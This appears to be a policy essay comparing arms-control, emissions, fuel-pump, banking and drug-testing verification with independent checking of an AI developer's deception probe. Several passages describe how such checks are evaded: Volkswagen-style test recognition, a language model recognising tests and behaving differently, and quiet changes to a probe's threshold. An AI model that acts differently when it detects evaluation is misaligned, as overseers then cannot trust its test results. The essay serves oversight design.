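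Members examine each type of aircraft and its sensors before it enters service. They fly it over ground targets of known size to find the lowest altitude at which its pictures are no sharper than the treaty allows, which is a resolution of 30 centimetres for ordinary cameras. People from both the observing and observed countries are on board during an observation flight, and any member can get copies of the pictures. A country that tampered with its cameras would therefore have to fool specialists from many countries, who could compare the results with pictures from other flights.

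Members of the Open Skies Treaty made more than 1,500 flights in its first two decades. The instruments worked well enough, and the most serious disputes were about where the aircraft could go. Russia limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad and kept aircraft away from a strip along part of its border with Georgia, which restricted what members could observe with the instruments. Members also disagreed about equipment in 2018, when the United States at first refused to certify a new Russian aircraft with digital cameras, but accepted it soon afterwards. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

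### Missile data under START I

During a test flight, a missile broadcasts telemetry, which is measurements such as its acceleration. Other countries can use these measurements to estimate how much weight the missile can carry and how many warheads it releases. In the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of encrypting telemetry in violation of an earlier agreement.

START I, in force from 1994 to 2009, banned the encryption and jamming of telemetry from missile flight tests, with a few exceptions. After each test, the country that launched the missile also had to hand over its recordings and the information needed to interpret them. The other country could compare these with the signals that its own ships, aircraft and ground stations had picked up, so a forged recording would have escaped detection only if it matched those signals.

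*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failures in the systems that verified START I, its successor New START, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. These systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This record would not include undiscovered violations, but it is still good for agreements between rivals. New START required the parties to share much less telemetry than START I did. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

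An AI evaluator could ask for something similar to the ban on encryption. The developer could agree to keep its models' written reasoning for the whole period under inspection and not to penalise what the models write there. The evaluator would also want a second source for some of the records, just as the countries had their own antennas.

### Chemical inspections

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Its inspectors bring their own equipment, but it has to be of an approved type, and the host can examine it on arrival. Inspectors can set their chemical analyser to report only substances on a list relevant to the treaty. Like an information barrier, this setting keeps the analyser from displaying a company's other chemicals.

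A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection almost anywhere in that member's country. Under managed access, the host can cover equipment, log off computers or ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random. If it withholds access, it must try to address the suspicion by other means.

When inspectors send samples away for analysis, they split them between at least two laboratories in different countries and add control samples whose contents they know. The laboratories must pass regular tests on samples the OPCW prepares. The host keeps a portion of each original sample so it can challenge a result it considers wrong.

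These methods have worked well for declared weapons. By July 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. The record on undeclared weapons is worse. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors later found gaps in its declaration. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW also concluded that the government had used sarin in 2017. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well managed access would work against a host that is hiding weapons.

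Split samples would be an inexpensive precaution for the AI evaluator in the invented case. The evaluator could give the same 500 transcripts to two teams of readers who don't know each other's verdicts, and include some transcripts with known lies. The developer could keep copies and contest any result.

### Where AI is easier to inspect, and where it is harder

Two radiation detectors always differ slightly, and an inspector may need weeks to establish that neither contains a hidden part. Software is much easier to copy, and an evaluator can check in seconds whether two copies of a probe are identical by comparing their hashes. If the evaluator examines one copy thoroughly, the findings apply to every other copy with the same hash, so the probe itself doesn't need to be selected at random.

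A developer can alter software and then restore the original without leaving marks, whereas arms control researchers have designed parts that nobody can copy. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes a detector whose internal structure scatters laser light in a unique pattern. The inspector records the pattern for many positions and angles, and later asks the host to repeat a few of these measurements, chosen at random. If the host has replaced or modified the detector, the patterns should no longer match. Files have no equivalent of this pattern, because a perfect copy has the same hash as the original.

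The computer that runs the software is harder to check than either. The 6502 is simple enough for both sides to understand, but far too slow to run a language model. Even a linear probe that reads 8,192 activations per token would take over two hours on a transcript of 2,000 tokens and about 13 years on all 50,000 transcripts, assuming one million clock cycles per second and 500 cycles for each multiplication and addition. The chip could recheck a handful of the developer's scores, but an evaluator would still have to trust a modern chip to produce the activations.

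AI models also have no equivalent of a radiation signature. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at the same energies everywhere, so a laboratory can certify a 3.5 kg sample and anyone can use it to test a detector. Nobody can certify a standard example of a model lying, so an evaluator has to create new planted cases for each model. An evaluator also cannot identify which model is running by measuring a physical property.

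Plutonium also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it, so the designers of the Trilateral system only had to ensure that the equipment measured the same way in open and secure mode. AI evaluators have the further problem that a language model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. This makes calibrating in the open and then measuring in secret less reliable for AI.

Secrecy, however, is less of an obstacle for AI evaluators than for weapons inspectors. No country will show a foreign inspector the design of a warhead, whereas AI companies already let some outsiders read internal transcripts under confidentiality agreements. Most of what the companies protect is commercially valuable, and they can share it with a few people on terms that limit the damage. An evaluator should therefore be reluctant to accept only a pass-or-fail result where a company could reasonably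 show the data. Information barriers make more sense for model weights, dangerous test questions and agreements between rival governments.

AI also changes much faster than weapons do. Specialists began work on the Trilateral equipment in 1997, and the Russian system, designed for a particular type of container, was ready for its demonstration twelve years later. AI companies release new models several times a year, so a purpose-built instrument that took even two years to agree on would probably be obsolete by the time it was ready. General methods, such as hashes and random sampling, should last longer.

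Baker concludes that, with preparation, the main foreseeable obstacles to an AI treaty would be no worse than those that negotiators overcame in nuclear arms control. For instance, countries worried about exposing their data centres have already accepted disclosures as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Baker thinks the preparation must include secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and an early, incomplete inspection system that governments can strengthen later.

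That conclusion seems sound for chips, which inspectors can count and locate much as they did missiles. Scher and colleagues rely on this in their proposed treaty, which would ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. The conclusion gives less support for judging a model's honesty. The successful treaties dealt with missiles, test explosions and nuclear material, whereas evaluating a deception probe is closer to confirming what a warhead is without seeing inside it. Inspectors have not yet used an information barrier on warheads under any treaty, and have only tried the method in prototypes and exercises.

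The case for starting with an incomplete system applies to both. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake. After Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while the IAEA was inspecting the country's declared sites, governments gave the agency more power to look for undeclared ones.

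## How regulators check instruments that companies own

Carmakers test their own cars' exhaust, petrol stations own their pumps, banks write their own risk models, and drug companies run their own laboratories. Regulators in all four fields rely on the results. Unlike weapons inspectors, these regulators can usually order a company to cooperate, but companies have still given them false or misleading results.

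### Cars that recognised the test

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the United States, it must test the model and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice describes the rules. The carmaker must follow a published test procedure and declare and justify every device that adjusts the emission controls. A device that weakens the controls in normal driving without a permitted reason is an illegal defeat device.

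In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market. They found that they couldn't meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides with a car that enough people would buy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* reports that they wrote software that recognised the test's published pattern of speeds. *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating* (Daly and Krisher, 2015) reports that the software also checked the steering wheel's position and the air pressure. The emission controls worked fully during a test, but the software cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

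A small outside study led to the discovery. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid West Virginia University about $69,000 for it, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The researchers drove three diesel cars around California carrying portable measuring equipment. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results below. The US limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

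| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, under 40% of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except on hilly rural roads (about 10 times) | Not tested in this laboratory |

The laboratory belonged to California's regulator and its readings were accurate, but the cars ran differently there than on the road. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, car B emitted an average of 0.26 g/km of nitrogen oxides, about 16 times its laboratory figure.

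Thompson and colleagues didn't name the makers or identify the cause, and they warned against generalizing from three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that cars A and B were Volkswagens.

Volkswagen then misled regulators for over 18 months by blaming technical faults. It also updated the software in existing cars, supposedly to improve durability and emissions, but the update helped the software recognise a test from the angle of the steering wheel. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, after the EPA and California refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. The refusal probably mattered as much as the measurements, because Volkswagen could explain away a discrepancy but couldn't sell cars without approval.

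EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 affected cars in the United States. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, in addition to much larger settlements to address the cars and the pollution. It also had to accept an independent monitor for three years. Volkswagen proposed the candidates, but the Justice Department chose the monitor, whom Volkswagen could not employ for at least two years afterwards. OpenAI's rules for its embedded evaluators also include waiting periods, but OpenAI chose the evaluators itself.

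### On-road tests and their limits

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA changed its testing. In a one-page letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), the agency told carmakers to expect extra tests under conditions that drivers might normally encounter. The letter didn't specify those conditions, so carmakers couldn't program cars to recognise them.

European researchers had reported a gap between laboratory and road emissions in 2011, and officials were already working on an on-road test when the scandal broke. The scandal sped up the legislation, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). New models have had to pass the test since September 2017. A car passes if

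emissions on the road ≤ laboratory limit × conformity factor

The conformity factor allows for the lower accuracy of portable equipment, and at first it also gave carmakers time to adapt. The laboratory limit for diesel cars is 80 mg/km. According to DieselNet's guide to the rules, *EU*, the factor fell from 2.1 to 1.43 and then to 1.10, which lowered permitted emissions from 168 to 114 and then to 88 mg/km.

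The test seems to have worked. Diesel cars built to the two previous standards emitted about 800 and 450 mg/km on the road. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on sale in Germany had met the 168 mg/km limit.

But the on-road test is also predictable. It doesn't cover temperatures below −7 °C or aggressive driving, so a carmaker could design a car that is clean only under the tested conditions. The European Court of Auditors suggests testing cars outside those conditions. The European Commission's *Clean Mobility* explains that, since 2019, authorities have had to carry out yearly checks on cars already in use, and independent parties can run officially recognised tests. These tests are expensive, which may limit how many outsiders run them.

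The European Union's Euro 7 regulation applies to new types of car from 29 November 2026. According to the European Parliament, it requires equipment in the car that monitors its exhaust. This could provide far more data than occasional tests, but carmakers will install the monitors, so regulators will still need portable equipment to check them.

High emissions on the road don't prove that a carmaker cheated. In July 2026, an English judge rejected most of the claims against five other carmakers after a trial that examined 20 sample vehicles. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the judge limited the term "defeat device" to devices whose purpose is to make emissions controls work differently when they sense a test. The claimants' lawyers said this was narrower than the interpretation elsewhere in Europe. An AI evaluator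 who finds that a model behaves worse in ordinary use than in tests should report the difference without assuming that the company intended it.

### Sealed fuel pumps and scales

A petrol station's own pump determines how much each customer pays. In most countries, an official body tests a sample of each design before anyone can sell it, a step called type approval. An inspector or licensed technician then checks each pump and seals the parts that could change its calibration. American inspectors usually pump five gallons into a metal can of certified volume. A pump in regular use is allowed to be off by up to 6 cubic inches, or about 0.5%. Shop scales go through similar steps, with certified weights instead of a can.

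A wire seal doesn't stop someone from changing an electronic pump's settings through its keypad. Many electronic pumps therefore have an event counter that nobody can reset and that goes up by one whenever anyone changes a calibration setting. If the counter read 47 at the last inspection and reads 49 now, someone has made two changes, even if the second restored the original setting. The EU's Measuring Instruments Directive also requires an instrument to identify its measuring software and keep evidence of any intervention.

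In the invented case, an event counter would reveal that the developer had changed the deception probe's threshold and restored it between visits, which hashes taken on each visit would miss. It would show less than an append-only log of every change, but would be easier to build and would reveal almost nothing confidential. The developer would have to run it on something its own engineers couldn't reset, such as a device the evaluator had sealed.

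Pump owners have also cheated by exploiting the inspection routine. In 1998, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged four men with installing computer chips that overstated how much petrol customers received. The chips reportedly gave correct readings at five and ten gallons, the amounts inspectors normally used. Customers raised suspicion by complaining that they had paid for more petrol than their tanks could hold. In 2017, police in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh found pumps with hidden chips that staff could switch on and off by remote control. The state then ordered wider checks of its petrol stations.

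Inspectors can beat the Los Angeles trick by pumping an unusual amount, such as 3.7 gallons, and the remote control by arriving as ordinary customers with a measuring tank hidden in the car. Both methods work because the pump, or the person operating it, can't detect the test. An evaluator could similarly have employees hide test cases in their ordinary work with a model, though a capable model might still recognise them.

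### Comparing a bank's forecasts with its losses

Large banks can use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. Supervisors can't measure a model's accuracy directly, but they can compare its forecasts with what happened, which is called backtesting. Each day, the model gives a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, the expected number of larger losses is

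250 × 0.01 = 2.5

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced the following zones in 1996. A bank's capital requirement was roughly its average recent loss estimate multiplied by the number in the third column.

| Days in 250 with a loss above the limit | Zone | Multiplier | Chance of this result if the model is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | 89% |
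| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.03% |

If a bank's average estimate was €100 million, moving from green to red raised its capital requirement from €300 million to €400 million. An estimate that is too low reduces the requirement at first, but it also makes losses above the estimate more likely, so the higher multiplier offsets part of the reduction.

The test usually clears accurate models but often misses bad ones. If a bank's losses exceed the limit on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the model still has a 44% chance of being placed in the green zone. At 3% of days, the chance is 13%. Supervisors therefore treat the yellow zone as a reason to investigate and don't rely on backtesting alone.

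A bank can also change its model before bad results accumulate. In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office adopted a new risk model while it was exceeding its risk limit. US Senate investigators found that the change cut the office's estimated risk from $132 million to $66 million. The office's trades later lost at least $6.2 billion. In its own review, JPMorgan found that staff had copied numbers between spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the risk estimate too low. In 2013, the bank agreed to pay about $920 million to American and British regulators.

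Dozens of government examiners had permanent desks at JPMorgan at the time. The Senate investigation found that they hadn't followed up when some of the office's regular reports stopped arriving. Evaluators embedded in an AI company could likewise work in the building every day and still miss a problem in a unit that nobody has assigned them to watch. The case also suggests that evaluators should ask about a missing report immediately.

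The Basel Committee's revised rules, published in 2019, keep the three zones but use multipliers from 1.5 to 2. They also require separate tests of each trading desk, so that one desk's bad forecasts aren't masked by good ones elsewhere in the bank. A desk with more than 12 excess losses in a year can't use the bank's own model to calculate its capital. An evaluator could likewise report the deception probe's results separately for each team that uses the AI model.

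The European Central Bank also sends inspection teams into the banks it supervises. They interview staff, check samples of loan files and rerun calculations. They can also ask for read-only access to the bank's systems, which lets them search for records themselves instead of waiting for the bank to select them, without accidentally changing anything. The bank normally gets at least five working days' notice, but inspectors may arrive without warning if they think notice would undermine the inspection.

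### Deleted and repeated drug tests

A drug company tests every batch in its own laboratory, often with a chromatograph, a machine that separates a sample into its ingredients and measures each one. Under US rules in force since 1997, software that keeps official records must have an audit trail, a time-stamped list of who created, changed or deleted each record. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask for a list of every run on a machine and compare it with the results the company reported. They look for deleted files, changes to the computer's clock, and runs labelled as trials shortly before an official test.

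Unreported runs matter because a company can repeat a test until it gets the result it wants, just as an AI developer can publish only its best score. A batch that passes half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three tries.

In 2005, Dinesh Thakur, a former employee of the Indian generic drug maker Ranbaxy, told the FDA that the company was inventing test results. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies in 2013, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. It admitted that it had run some shelf-life tests weeks or months later than the dates it gave the FDA.

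The problems continued after the penalty. In January 2014, FDA inspectors found that staff at Ranbaxy's factory in Toansa, in northern India, had retested materials that failed until they got acceptable results, and hadn't reported or investigated the failures. The FDA banned the factory from supplying ingredients for American medicines.

In 2018 guidance, the FDA told companies to review audit trails themselves and to consider all test results, including failures, when deciding whether to release a batch. In 2025, it also said it would make more unannounced inspections of foreign factories. Many of these factories used to get up to 12 weeks' notice, while American factories usually got none.

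An audit trail would be easy to require for a deception probe, and an evaluator could use it to check how often the developer had run the probe and at which thresholds. It should include the runs that engineers called tests. But a log of the probe's runs doesn't prove which model produced the activations, just as an instrument's audit trail doesn't show whether a sample came from the right batch.

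### Which of these safeguards AI evaluation has

In all four fields, regulators got better results when they had a measurement the company didn't control, could test without warning, and could punish tampering. They could also stop the company from selling its product or using its instrument. Each of these conditions is partly in place for AI evaluation.

| Safeguard | Examples from other fields | AI evaluation in December 2026 |
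|---|---|---|
| A second measurement | Portable exhaust tests, certified cans, trading losses | Outsiders can test public models freely, but need the developer's help with internal models and records |
| Surprise | Unannounced laboratory visits, hidden test purchases | Outsiders can test public models without warning, but arrange access to internal systems in advance |
| Penalties for tampering | Fines and prosecutions | Some laws punish false statements or misleading information |
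| Power to stop sales or use | Refused approvals, import bans, sealed-off pumps | Evaluators have none, though the European Commission has some |

Charnock and colleagues list banking, food production and drug manufacturing among the industries that already use on-site inspection. In AI, however, Brundage and colleagues found that developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

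Existing penalties mostly concern what a company tells people. California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the billions Volkswagen paid. A developer that quietly raised its probe's threshold and accurately reported 200 flags might not have broken the rule. In many places, tampering with a sealed fuel pump is itself an offence, so an inspector only has to show that someone altered the pump. AI evaluators would benefit from a similar rule for instruments that a developer has registered with them.

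Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can require a company to withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine companies that refuse access or supply misleading information up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are the closest to those that worked against Volkswagen, but the Commission would still need a reliable measurement to know when to use them.

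The comparison with other fields is weakest on reference measures, because AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent of the certified can that inspectors use to test fuel pumps. A tolerance of 0.5% makes sense for a pump because everyone agrees on the size of a gallon. A regulator couldn't set a comparable tolerance for deception probes, because each probe's error rate depends on which lies the evaluator plants.

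AI evaluators also have few outcomes to compare with forecasts of serious harm. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model will commit serious sabotage at no more than 1% a year. A bank's model produces a testable forecast every trading day, or about 250 a year, but the developer's claim produces only one a year. Collecting 250 results from one company would take 250 years, and the company would replace the model long before then.

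Evaluators can use the Basel method for more common events. The developer in the invented case could forecast that at most 1% of the transcripts its probe passes contain a lie. Each month, the evaluator would read a random 250 of the passed transcripts, which would take about 21 hours at five minutes each. If exactly 1% contained lies, the evaluator would expect to find 2.5 such transcripts on average, and the zones in the Basel table would apply with the same probabilities. Finding ten or more would be strong evidence that the forecast was too low. The evaluator would still have to recognise the lies, whereas a bank's losses appear in its accounts.
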